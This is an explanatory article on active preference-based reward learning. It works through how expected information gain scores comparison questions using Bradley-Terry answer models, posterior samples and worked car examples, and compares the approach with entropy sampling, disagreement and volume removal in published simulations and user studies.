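# Choosing preference questions by expected information gain, and why this is hard with neural reward models

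## What does a system need before it can choose which preference question to ask?

Preference-based reward learning is a machine learning method for inferring what a person values from their choices between options. A program shows the person two pieces of behaviour or text, and the person picks the better one. After enough picks, the program can score behaviour that nobody has judged. Engineers use the method when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Developers of language models also use the method, asking people to compare two replies to the same prompt.

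In the active version of the method, the program also chooses which pair to show next. One rule for choosing, expected information gain, scores each possible question by how much its answer should reduce the program's uncertainty about what the person values. To compute this score, the program needs a way to predict the person's answers from their values, a way to represent its uncertainty, and a supply of questions.

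### Why answers are scarce

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per answer on average. The team trained on 700 human answers for the standard robotics tasks, or about 35 minutes to an hour of one person's time. Their experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. That is practical for one robot in a simulator, but less so for a household robot that has to learn each owner's tastes.

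Each answer also carries little information. A bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss, and an answer with two possible values carries at most one bit on average. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) illustrates this limit with a car at an intersection. A person who compares a clip of the car speeding up with one of it slowing down supplies at most one bit. Identifying one reward among 1,024 equally likely candidates takes at least ten such answers, and ten are enough only if every answer is reliable and splits the remaining candidates in half.

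A demonstration gives more information than an answer to a preference question, because the person steering the robot supplies an action at every moment. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, makes this comparison but still favours questions because people often demonstrate badly. A robot arm with many joints is hard to steer, and people do not always drive the way they would like a car to drive them. Questions also tend to yield less information as learning goes on. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) cites this expected decline and the one-bit limit on each answer as reasons to choose questions carefully.

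### From a reward to a predicted answer

A reward function assigns every behaviour a number, which is higher for behaviour the person values more. Researchers assume that the person chooses as if guided by such a function, and the program's task is to recover it. To do this, the program uses a reward model, a function with adjustable parameters that predicts how much the person values a behaviour or a text.

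The simplest reward model is a weighted sum of features. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) use one in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*. They describe each trajectory (the sequence of a robot's states and actions) by a list of measured features, and the model's parameters are the weights on those features. For a car, the features might include its speed and its distance from the edge of the road. Christiano and colleagues instead used deep neural networks, which need no hand-made features but have far more parameters. Their networks score each moment of a clip, and the sum of these scores is the clip's return.

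A preference query is a question that shows a person two or more options and asks which is better. To learn from the reply, the program needs an answer model: the probability of each possible answer, given a reward function. Nearly everyone in the field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from two statisticians who published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. With R(A) and R(B) for the returns of the two options, the probability that the person prefers A is

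$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Christiano and colleagues note that Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. The difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose that A's return exceeds B's by 1 and that β is 1. Then the probability of the answer "A" is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. A gap of 2 raises it to 0.88, and a gap of 0 leaves a coin toss. The parameter β, the temperature, sets how faithfully the person's answers follow the reward. At β = 0 every answer is a coin toss whatever the gap. At β = 5 a gap of 1 already gives 0.993. (The name is a little confusing, since in physics a higher temperature means more disorder, and here a higher β means less. Bıyık's term, "rationality coefficient", points in the right direction.)

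The formula depends only on the difference between the returns, so adding a constant to every return changes no prediction. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward. Researchers cannot determine from comparisons alone where zero lies, or distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones, so they fix the scale by convention. Biyik and colleagues, for instance, restrict the weight vector to a length of at most 1.

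As the gap grows, the formula's predicted chance of a "wrong" answer shrinks towards zero, but real people still make mistakes when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this known flaw by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of any answer then never exceeds 95%, and the 0.73 above becomes 0.71.

### From answers to a posterior

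The answer model gives the probability of each answer under a given reward. Learning from an answer requires the probability of each reward given that answer, which the program computes with Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward before any answers. The likelihood of a candidate is the probability that the answer model gives, under that candidate, to the answer the person chose. The program multiplies each candidate's prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives the posterior, the probability distribution over reward parameters after the answers so far.

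In this version of the example with the car at the intersection, there are only two candidate rewards. The "haste" reward gives the clip in which the car speeds up a return 1 higher than the clip in which it slows down, and the "caution" reward does the reverse. The program starts by assigning the two rewards equal probability, and β is 1. The person then picks the clip in which the car slows down.

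| Candidate reward | Prior | Likelihood of the answer | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haste | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.135 | 0.27 |
| Caution | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.365 | 0.73 |

One answer has moved the program's odds on "caution" from even to nearly three to one. A second answer of the same kind would raise the probability of "caution" to 0.88, while a contrary one would return it to 0.50.

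Suppose the program instead asks a second question comparing a clip in which the car scrapes a barrier with one in which it does not. Both candidates score the clean clip 3 higher, so each predicts with probability 0.95 that the person will prefer it. Whichever clip the person chooses, the two likelihoods are equal, and the posterior stays at 0.27 and 0.73. The answer takes the person several seconds, and the program learns nothing from it about haste and caution. To avoid such questions, the program needs at least two plausible candidates whose predictions it can compare before asking.

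Ordinary training of a reward model adjusts the parameters until the predicted answers match the recorded ones as closely as possible, which produces a single setting of the parameters. Bıyık calls this a point estimate and contrasts it with a distribution over reward functions, which also captures how uncertain the estimate is. A point estimate is often enough to train a robot, but it is not enough to choose questions.

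With more than one answer the likelihoods simply multiply:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{answers}) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\,\prod_{i} P(\text{answer}_i \mid \text{query}_i, \theta)$$

where θ stands for the parameters of the reward model. The product rests on an assumption that Bıyık states openly, that each answer depends only on the current question and on the person's reward. Someone who gets bored, or whose taste shifts halfway through the session, breaks it.

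The parameters of real reward models are continuous, so the program cannot list every possible setting in a table. Instead, it works with posterior samples, each of which is a complete setting of the parameters drawn from the posterior. Biyik and colleagues draw theirs with a Metropolis algorithm, which takes a random walk through the space of weights and spends more time where the posterior is high. Sampling is routine for a handful of weights, but it causes most of the trouble when the reward model is a neural network.

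### Uncertainty in bits

To compare questions, the program needs a number for how uncertain it is. The standard choice is entropy. For a set of possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and the unit is the bit. An answer that could go either way with probability 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two possibilities. If the program can predict the answer with probability 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and at 0.99 it is 0.08. These figures cap the average yield of a question: one whose answer the program already knows with 99% confidence cannot teach it more than 0.08 bits on average.

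The same formula applies to the posterior. In the car example, the program starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the reward, since the two candidates are equally likely. After the first answer, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the entropy is 0.84 bits. The answer removed only 0.16 bits, far less than the maximum of 1, because a person with the "haste" reward would also have picked the slower clip 27% of the time. A second answer in favour of caution would reduce the entropy to 0.53 bits, but a contrary one would raise it back to 1. Because a single answer can leave the program less certain than before, criteria for choosing questions average over the possible answers. The average drop in the entropy of the posterior is the mutual information between the answer and the reward parameters, also called expected information gain.

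### The active learning loop

With these pieces in place, the procedure is short.

1. Start from a prior over the parameters of the reward model, or from a posterior based on a few initial answers.
2. Score the candidate queries with an acquisition function, a formula that turns the current posterior and a query into a number.
3. Show the person the query with the highest score and record the answer.
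4. Update the posterior with Bayes' rule.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the budget of questions runs out.

The query budget can be small. Most experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) were limited to 60 queries per task.

The loop plans only one question ahead. Ideally it would plan the whole series, with a branch for each possible reply, but Biyik and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves large cases in reasonable time. In practice, researchers usually pick the best next question and repeat the process after each reply. These greedy choices tend to work well.

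Even so, the person has to wait while the program updates the posterior and searches for the next query. Biyik and colleagues report that participants in an earlier user study complained about the speed. To address this, they choose questions in batches, which saves time and lets several people answer in parallel. However, the program can't use the answer to one question in a batch to choose another in the same batch.

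### Where the candidate questions come from

Step 2 requires candidate questions. In pool-based selection, the program picks a pair from a fixed collection of clips or texts. A collection of N items gives N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so a thousand clips yield 499,500 possible questions. In query synthesis, the program constructs new options. For a robot, this means searching for the starting positions and sequences of actions that maximize the acquisition function.

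Synthesis can produce questions that no pool contains, but it is slow, and the questions can be meaningless to the person who has to answer them. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes a 1992 experiment by Baum and Lang in which a program generated images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the images were hybrids that resembled no character, and Settles suspects that synthesised text would similarly become gibberish. He gives a counterexample of a laboratory robot that designed its own yeast growth experiments, at a hundredth of the cost of randomly generated ones. The labels came from whether the yeast grew, so nobody had to understand the question. Preference queries do need a person to understand them, so a pool of realistic options is safer, and Zhou and Biyik use one.

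The pool also supplies a natural baseline, random querying, in which the program draws each question uniformly from the pool without scoring any. An acquisition function has to beat this baseline to be worth computing. In an example from Settles, a classifier learned to sort messages about baseball from messages about hockey, and the active method requested labels for the messages the classifier was least certain about. After 30 labels, its accuracy was 0.810, compared with 0.730 for random querying.

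That margin is not typical of every problem. *Baseline Methods for Active Learning*, which describes a set of simple entries to a public competition, reports that random selection was "surprisingly effective" and competitive with more complex strategies. An acquisition function that relies on a poor posterior may do worse than random querying, which needs no posterior and so is unaffected by errors in it.

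## How does expected information gain score a question?

The expected information gain of a question is the average drop in the posterior's entropy over the answers the person might give, weighted by their probabilities. In the example of the car at the intersection, the program had 0.84 bits of uncertainty after the first answer, with "caution" at 0.73 and "haste" at 0.27. Suppose it shows the same two clips again. With probability 0.61 (0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27), the person will pick the slower clip again, and the uncertainty will fall to 0.53 bits. With probability 0.39, the person will pick the faster clip, and the uncertainty will rise to 1 bit. The weighted average of the two outcomes is 0.71 bits, so repeating the question has an expected information gain of 0.13 bits.

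### Three forms of the same quantity

Write Q for a query, y for the answer, θ for the parameters of the reward model and p(θ) for the posterior after the answers so far. The definition is then

$$\text{EIG}(Q) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(\theta \mid y, Q)\big]$$

where H(θ) is the entropy of the posterior now, and the second term is its average entropy after the answer.

The second form measures how far the answer will move the posterior. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares a new distribution with an old one by averaging log(new probability / old probability), weighted by the new probabilities. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

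$$\text{EIG}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid y, Q)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)\Big]$$

For the repeated question about the car, the two forms give different values for each answer but the same average:

| The person picks | Probability | Drop in entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slower clip again | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| The faster clip | 0.39 | −0.16 | 0.17 |
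| Average | | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The contrary answer makes the program less certain, so its drop in entropy is negative. Its divergence is still positive, because the probabilities change from 0.73 and 0.27 back to 0.5 each. In their survey *Optimal experimental design*, Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) note that the average drop in entropy is never negative, even though the drop from a single answer can be. The average is zero only if the answer is statistically independent of the parameters.

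The third form contains no entropy of the parameters at all:

$$\text{EIG}(Q) = H(y \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(y \mid Q, \theta)\big]$$

The first term is the entropy of the answer the program now predicts by averaging over all the plausible rewards. The second is the entropy the answer would have if the reward were known, averaged over the posterior. For the car, the predicted answer has probability 0.61 and an entropy of 0.97 bits. Under either reward alone, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the entropy is 0.84 bits. The difference is again 0.13 bits.

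All three forms follow from one line of algebra. Bayes' rule says that an answer changes the probability of a reward by the same factor by which that reward changes the probability of the answer:

$$\frac{p(\theta \mid y, Q)}{p(\theta)} = \frac{P(y \mid Q, \theta)}{P(y \mid Q)}$$

We take the logarithm of both sides and average over all combinations of reward and answer, weighting each by its probability. Splitting the left side into two terms gives the drop in parameter entropy, while grouping it by answer gives the expected divergence. Splitting the right side into two terms gives the difference of answer entropies.

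The third form also shows that a question with two possible answers can never score above 1 bit, since the first term cannot exceed 1 and the second, which is subtracted, cannot be negative. The score also does not depend on the units chosen for the parameters. Expressing a continuous weight in thousandths instead of whole units adds about 10 bits to its entropy both before and after the answer, so the added bits cancel. Huan and colleagues point out that the score is unchanged by any one-to-one change of parameters.

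### From parameter entropies to answer entropies

The criterion comes from statistics. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) derived a measure from Claude Shannon's work on information and used it to choose experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". As *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* presents the proposal, the value of a result is the negative entropy of the final posterior, and the best experiment is the one whose result has the highest expected value.

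In 1979, José Bernardo justified expected information gain using decision theory, which Lindley had not done. Huan and colleagues summarise the argument. Bernardo treated reporting a probability distribution as a decision and asked how to score it. He required that honest reporting maximise the expected score, and that the score depend only on the probability the report gave to the true value. These two requirements lead to a logarithmic score, and the expected improvement in that score is the expected information gain.

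MacKay (1992) used information measures of this kind to choose training data for a learning program. In his account, one advantage is that the choice does not depend on later tests or losses. For preference questions, this means that a program can choose what to ask before anyone has decided which tasks the robot will do. MacKay derived three criteria, each for a different thing one might want information about. In the abstract of *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, he warns that all three assume that the true function is among the candidates, which "may prove to be their main weakness".

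MacKay and several later researchers worked with the first form, the entropy of the parameters. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) explain in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* that this entropy is usually intractable when there are many parameters. A grid over the parameter space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and estimates of entropy from samples are biased. The earlier work therefore replaced the posterior with a Gaussian or low-dimensional approximation and computed the entropy of that. For a Gaussian process, a model that puts a probability distribution on functions, the parameter space has infinitely many dimensions and the first form is not well defined.

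The first form also needs a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate question. With a pool of a thousand clips and two possible answers per question, the program would have to compute 999,000 hypothetical posteriors before asking anything.

Houlsby and colleagues avoid both problems by using the third form. The entropy of a yes-or-no answer depends on a single probability, however many parameters the reward model has. The formula uses the current posterior, so the program computes it once per round and uses it to score the whole pool. The identity predates their 2011 work. Sebastiani and Wynn had worked with the entropies of outcomes in 2000, for regression problems with constant measurement noise. Houlsby and colleagues' contribution was to apply the full criterion to classification and preference learning, where the noise varies from question to question.

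They called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, and many papers use that name for expected information gain. The "disagreement" in the name is between settings of the parameters that each predict an answer confidently but predict different ones. (It is not the same as disagreement in the sense of a variance across reward models, which is a separate acquisition function and scores some questions quite differently.)

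The third form still requires a posterior, because both of its terms average over one. Houlsby and colleagues measured how much information is lost on a medical dataset when questions are chosen with a poor posterior. They took long runs of posterior sampling as the gold standard, used the same criterion to pick questions under approximations that need less computation, and compared the information in the chosen question with that in the best available one. The loss was about 7.5% with expectation propagation, an iterative method that fits a Gaussian, and about 42% with the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian at the posterior's peak.

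### Total uncertainty minus answer noise

In the third form, the first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second term is answer noise, the part that would remain even if the reward were known exactly. Subtracting it leaves model uncertainty, which more data about the reward can remove.

This explains why the question about the clip of the car scraping a barrier fails. Both candidate rewards predict that the person will choose the clean clip with probability 0.95. The total uncertainty is 0.29 bits, but all of it is answer noise, so the gain is zero.

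A question can also be worthless when the answer is as unpredictable as possible. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that has to learn how fast it should reach for a plate. Any preferred speed between 0 and 10 metres per second is equally likely. Asking an infallible person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 would rule out half of the possibilities, but a real person cannot tell the two motions apart and will answer more or less at random. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, but the answer noise is nearly 1 bit as well.

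Bıyık and colleagues call the two terms the robot's uncertainty and the human's uncertainty. A question scores highest when the robot cannot predict the answer but the person can give it with confidence, so the criterion favours easy questions without a separate term for ease. They made this argument against volume removal, an older acquisition function for reward learning that can favour questions with nearly identical options.

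The "human's uncertainty" in the formula is the answer model's estimate of it. If a question has a large enough gap in return to be easy under the Bradley-Terry model with the chosen β, the program treats it as easy, even if the person finds it hard. Bıyık and colleagues list this dependence on the model's accuracy as a limitation of their method.

### Computing the score from posterior samples

To compute either term exactly, the program would have to average over every possible setting of θ. Bıyık and colleagues replace this average with one over M posterior samples θ₁, …, θ_M:

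$$\text{EIG}(Q) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{y} \sum_{m=1}^{M} P(y \mid Q, \theta_m)\, \log_2 \frac{M \cdot P(y \mid Q, \theta_m)}{\sum_{m'=1}^{M} P(y \mid Q, \theta_{m'})}$$

The fraction inside the logarithm is one sample's probability for the answer divided by the average probability over all the samples. It exceeds 1 if that sample favours the answer more than the others do. In practice, the calculation for one query has four steps:

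1. Compute the probability of each answer under each of the M samples, using the answer model.
2. Average these probabilities over the samples and take the entropy of the average.
3. Take the entropy of each sample's own prediction and average the M entropies.
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from the result of step 2.

Scoring questions takes little computation once the samples exist. With 100 samples and a thousand clips, the program computes and stores 100,000 returns, one for each combination of sample and clip. Scoring each of the 499,500 questions then takes only some arithmetic on those returns.

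The method needs so little computation because a preference query has few possible answers. With two or three answers, the program can sum over them directly and use the same M samples for both terms. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reviews the general problem, in which the outcome of an experiment may be a continuous measurement. The program then cannot list every outcome, so it has to simulate outcomes and, for each one, draw a further set of samples to estimate how likely that outcome was. The amount of computation grows with the product of the two sample sizes, and the estimates converge slowly.

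The formula approaches the exact score as M grows, but is less accurate with few samples. With M = 1, the sample's prediction equals the average prediction, so the logarithm is zero and every question scores zero. A program with a single trained reward model therefore cannot use the criterion. Zhou and Biyik use the same formula with neural networks, and most of their method is for producing the samples.

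### Four rewards and three queries

Suppose the posterior consists of four equally likely rewards, or 2 bits of uncertainty, and the program can ask one of three queries. For the "toss-up" query, the person is indifferent between the options under every reward. The "clear split" query divides the rewards into two pairs that predict opposite answers with confidence. The "blurred split" query divides them into the same pairs, but two of the rewards predict their answer only weakly.

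| Query | Probability of preferring A under each reward | Answer entropy | Average answer noise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss-up | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Clear split | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Blurred split | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The average probability of "A" is 0.5 in every row, so the answer entropy is always 1 bit. The scores differ only because of the noise. For the clear split, each reward predicts its answer with probability 0.95, so the entropy under each reward is 0.29 bits. For the blurred split, the entropy is 0.47 bits under the two rewards with strong predictions and 0.97 bits under the two with weak ones, for an average of 0.72 bits.

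Computing the posteriors gives the same figures. If the person answers "A" to the clear split, the four probabilities become 0.475, 0.475, 0.025 and 0.025. Their entropy is 1.29 bits, which is 0.71 less than before. The same answer to the blurred split gives 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, with an entropy of 1.72 bits, or 0.28 less than before.

The scores change after every answer. Once the person has answered "A" to the clear split, asking it again scores only 0.17 bits, because two of the rewards are already unlikely. A query that separates the two rewards that are still likely, with probabilities 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.05, would still score 0.71 bits, so the program would ask it next if the pool contained it.

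### Comparison with entropy and disagreement

Entropy sampling is the acquisition function that uses only the first term of the third form. It selects the question whose answer the program can predict least well. In the example, it gives all three queries the maximum score of 1 bit, so it would be as likely to ask the toss-up, which teaches the program nothing, as the clear split. Entropy sampling is appealing because it can be computed with a single reward model.

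When the answer noise is the same for every question, subtracting it does not change the ranking, so entropy sampling picks the same questions as information gain. Huan and colleagues give the example of a measurement with fixed-size noise. In the Bradley-Terry model, however, the noise depends on the gap between the two returns, falling from one bit at a gap of zero to almost nothing at a large gap. Entropy sampling therefore tends to pick comparisons between equally good options, which are the hardest to answer.

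Disagreement does use several reward models. Zhou and Biyik describe it as the most common acquisition function based on uncertainty, and define it as the variance of the models' votes, where each model votes for the option it predicts the person will prefer. The toss-up usually gets a low score, because four models that all predict 0.5 cast the same vote if the program breaks ties by a fixed rule. However, the clear split and the blurred split both produce two votes for A and two for B, so they get the same score of 0.25, although the clear split has two and a half times the expected information gain.

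The loss can be much larger. If a query has probabilities of 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49, the votes again divide evenly and the variance is again 0.25, but the information gain is 0.0003 bits, about 2,500 times less than for the clear split.

An obvious repair is to take the variance of the predicted probabilities instead of the votes. This gives 0 for the toss-up, 0.20 for the clear split and 0.085 for the blurred split, which is the same order as information gain. The two scores are close relatives. If the predictions do not differ much, expanding the entropy around the average prediction p̄ gives

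$$\text{EIG}(Q) \approx \frac{\text{variance of the predicted probabilities}}{2 \ln 2 \;\cdot\; \bar p\,(1 - \bar p)}$$

When the average prediction is near 0.5, the denominator hardly varies, and the rankings by variance and by information gain agree. They can differ when one answer is much more likely than the other. For example, a query with probabilities 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 has a higher variance than one with 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.80 (0.010 against 0.007), but a lower information gain (0.03 bits against 0.08). The person will nearly always answer "A" to the second query, and the program will learn little. But information gain fully counts what the program learns from the rare answer "B", which comes about 6% of the time and raises the probability of the fourth reward from 0.25 to 0.87.

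Houlsby and colleagues tested these differences using Gaussian processes to classify data points. One artificial dataset had a block of noisy points on the boundary between the two classes, where even a perfect model could not predict the label. Entropy sampling did badly on this dataset, and so did query by committee, an older method that, like disagreement, counts the votes of several sampled models. On a noise-free dataset arranged like a checkerboard, entropy sampling matched information gain, as the theory predicts, because without noise the second term is zero and each model's vote is also its full prediction.

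Houlsby and colleagues also compared how many labels each method needed to reach 97.5% of the performance available from the whole pool. Entropy sampling and query by committee came close to information gain across the classification datasets, but needed more labels on at least three quarters of them. The Informative Vector Machine, which uses the same criterion but computes it from approximate parameter entropies, did significantly worse, even on datasets with little noise. They attribute this to its approximations.

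Entropy sampling did as well as information gain on many of the real datasets, which Houlsby and colleagues take as a sign that the labels contained almost no noise. Preference answers are usually noisier. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person picks the worse option 27% of the time when β is 1 and the returns differ by 1.

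## How well does it work when the reward has few parameters?

The clearest evidence for expected information gain comes from linear rewards, which describe what a person wants with a few weights. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues learned four weights each for a simulated car, a machine that tosses an object into baskets and a robot arm, and six for an abstract control problem. With so few weights, a program can quickly draw good posterior samples and score half a million questions after every answer.

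### A reward with four weights

The formula for a linear reward, or weighted sum of features, is

$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \varphi(\xi) = w_1 \varphi_1(\xi) + w_2 \varphi_2(\xi) + \dots$$

Here ξ is a trajectory, φ(ξ) is the list of its features, and the weights w are the parameters to learn. The car's four features measure how close it stays to the centre of a lane, how far its speed is from a target, how closely its heading follows the road, and how close it comes to another car.

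The speed feature is the squared difference between the car's speed and the target speed, so a single negative weight penalizes driving either too fast or too slowly. The reward is linear in the features but quadratic in the speed. However, the designer has to choose this quadratic form in advance, and no number of answers to preference questions will correct a badly chosen feature.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the answer to a question depends only on the difference between the two lists of features:

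$$P(A \succ B \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot \psi}}, \qquad \psi = \varphi(A) - \varphi(B)$$

For the car, this reduces every question to four numbers. The procedure is then:

1. Generate 500,000 pairs of trajectories from random actions, and store the feature difference ψ for each pair.
2. Draw 100 weight vectors from the posterior.
3. Compute the expected information gain of every stored pair from those samples.
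4. Show the person the best pair, record the answer and return to step 2.

### Drawing the weights

For step 2, Bıyık and colleagues use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a random walk that spends more time where the posterior is high. The program starts at a weight vector w and proposes a random vector w′ nearby. It moves to w′ if the posterior is higher there, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the posterior at w′ divided by the posterior at w. Suppose the prior is uniform and the recorded answers have a joint probability of 0.02 under w and 0.01 under w′. The program then moves half of the time, and otherwise stays at w and records it as another sample.

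The algorithm uses only ratios of posterior values. The normalizing constant in Bayes' rule is hard to compute, but it is the same for w and w′, so it cancels.

After 15 answers about the car, evaluating the posterior at a new point takes 60 multiplications and 15 exponentials, so ten thousand steps of the walk take a fraction of a second. The walk also has only a small region to explore, because the weights lie within a ball of radius 1 in four dimensions. The posterior has no separate peaks that the walk could miss, because the logarithm of each Bradley-Terry likelihood is a concave function of the weights, meaning that it never curves upwards, and a sum of concave functions is also concave.

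Step 3 takes more arithmetic, with 50 million probabilities to compute, but each one needs only the product of two short lists.

### Volume removal and the question with identical options

The standard acquisition function for linear rewards had been volume removal, which Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues applied to reward learning in 2017. It starts from the multiplication in Bayes' rule but leaves out the rescaling. After an answer y, the program multiplies the prior probability of each reward by the likelihood of y, and the total drops from 1 to P(y | Q), the probability the program had given to that answer. The "removed volume" is the difference, 1 − P(y | Q). Averaging over the possible answers gives the score:

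$$\text{VR}(Q) = \sum_y P(y \mid Q)\,\big(1 - P(y \mid Q)\big) = 1 - \sum_y P(y \mid Q)^2$$

An unexpected answer rules out more than an expected one, but the volume removal formula contains only the average prediction and has no term for answer noise. With two options and an average prediction of p, the formula equals 2p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.5 and ranks questions exactly as entropy sampling does. In the earlier example with four rewards, volume removal gives the toss-up, the clear split and the blurred split a score of 0.5 each.

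Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question whose options are all the same trajectory maximises volume removal. The volume removal score is 1 minus the sum of the squares of the K answers' average predicted probabilities. Since these probabilities add up to 1, the sum of their squares is smallest when each is 1/K, which gives a maximum score of 1 − 1/K. Identical options reach this maximum because every reward predicts each answer with probability 1/K. Information gain gives the same question a score of zero, the lowest possible, because its answer entropy and answer noise are both log₂ K bits.

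Volume removal had still worked in earlier experiments, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to imperfect optimisation. The score has many local peaks, and a search usually stops at one of them before it reaches a question with identical options, so a better search could have produced worse questions.

One partial fix is to let the person answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues add this third answer with a parameter δ for the smallest difference a person notices. When δ is 1 and the options are identical, the model gives "about equal" a probability of 0.46 and each of the two options 0.27. Volume removal then scores this useless question at 0.64, which is now below the maximum of 0.67 for three answers but still close to it.

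### The simulations of 2019

To compare the two criteria, Bıyık and colleagues drew 100 random weight vectors and simulated a person for each, on all four tasks. They measured progress by alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the true weights w* and the posterior samples:

$$m = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{w^{*} \cdot w_i}{\lVert w^{*}\rVert\,\lVert w_i\rVert}$$

An alignment of 1 means every sample points in the true direction, and 0 means the samples are on average unrelated to it. At 0.9, the typical sample is about 26 degrees off. The cosine doesn't depend on the length of the vectors, which suits a reward whose scale is partly set by convention.

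Learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal on all four tasks, with and without the "about equal" answer. It was also faster on the three tasks where the team repeated the test with a search over continuous actions instead of the pool of 500,000 pairs. The simulated people made fewer mistakes on questions chosen by information gain, especially the first few, where a wrong answer most misdirects the choice of later questions.

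Allowing an "about equal" answer helped both criteria. To find out why, the team ran a version in which the program discarded every such answer and asked another question. Learning slowed on the car, the tosser and the arm, so part of the benefit had come from the information in those answers. The extra option was still better than a forced choice when the program had to learn δ along with the weights.

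These simulations favour the method. The simulated people had rewards that were linear in exactly the features the program used, and they answered according to the program's own answer model. The main comparison was also with volume removal, a criterion with a proven defect. Bıyık and colleagues also compared the rate of wrong answers under information gain and random querying, and information gain was only slightly better.

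### The user studies of 2019

The same team then tested both criteria with 15 people on the simulated car and tosser, and with 12 on a real Fetch robot, a mobile base with one arm. Each participant first ranked the features, described in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 questions per task, 15 chosen by each criterion and shuffled together, without knowing which criterion had chosen which question.

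After each question, participants rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale. They found the information gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also said whether they could tell the two options apart. Volume removal produced significantly more indistinguishable pairs for the car (p < 0.05) and the tosser (p < 0.005), but the difference for the Fetch robot was not significant.

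At the end of the car and tosser sessions, participants compared two trajectories, each optimised for the weights learned with one of the criteria. On both tasks, they preferred the trajectory from information gain (p < 0.05). The team left the Fetch robot out of this comparison because optimising a trajectory for it took too much computation.

The ease ratings are the more important result, because the simulations could not test whether the program's formula for a question's difficulty matches what people find hard. The ratings show that it roughly did on these tasks. The final comparison is good evidence that information gain is better than volume removal. Participants were never given randomly chosen questions, so the comparison does not show how many of the 15 questions the program saved relative to random querying.

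### Starting from a demonstration

Later work kept the formula but changed other parts of the method. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) had the person demonstrate the task by steering the robot before the first question. They used the demonstration as evidence about the weights, so a weight vector becomes more probable the higher the demonstration's reward under it. The resulting distribution over weights is the prior for the questions.

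In simulations where volume removal chose the questions, one demonstration plus 10 questions brought the program as close to the true weights as 30 questions alone did for the car, 35 for a lunar lander and 20 for the Fetch arm. More demonstrations did not always help. On the Fetch arm, which is hard to steer well, three demonstrations gave a worse starting estimate than one, because they led the program to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

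In a study with 15 people, participants preferred a Fetch robot trained with one demonstration and 15 questions to one trained with five demonstrations. Several complained about the wait, because the program took about 45 seconds to generate each question. When comparing information gain with volume removal, the team used a stored pool of 500,000 pairs to speed up the computation.

The article also has a theorem that collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as collecting them last. The proof works for a single question, because the best question given the demonstration is at least as informative as one chosen without it. For a series of questions, the proof also requires that the questions the program chooses one at a time after the demonstrations yield at least as much total information as the series it would have chosen without them, and the article doesn't prove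 this.

### Is the next best question part of a good plan?

A program can pick the best next question each time instead of planning the whole series. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues gave a guarantee for this greedy method. Choosing k × ln(1/ε) questions greedily yields at least a fraction 1 − ε of the information from the best series of k questions. With ε = 0.05, three times as many questions would be enough to get 95% of the information.

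The guarantee depends on submodularity, or diminishing returns. This means that a question adds less information to a larger set of questions than to a smaller one. Information gain has this property when each answer depends only on its question and the reward. In the example of the car at the intersection, the first question adds 0.16 bits, a repeat adds 0.13, and a second repeat adds 0.10 on average.

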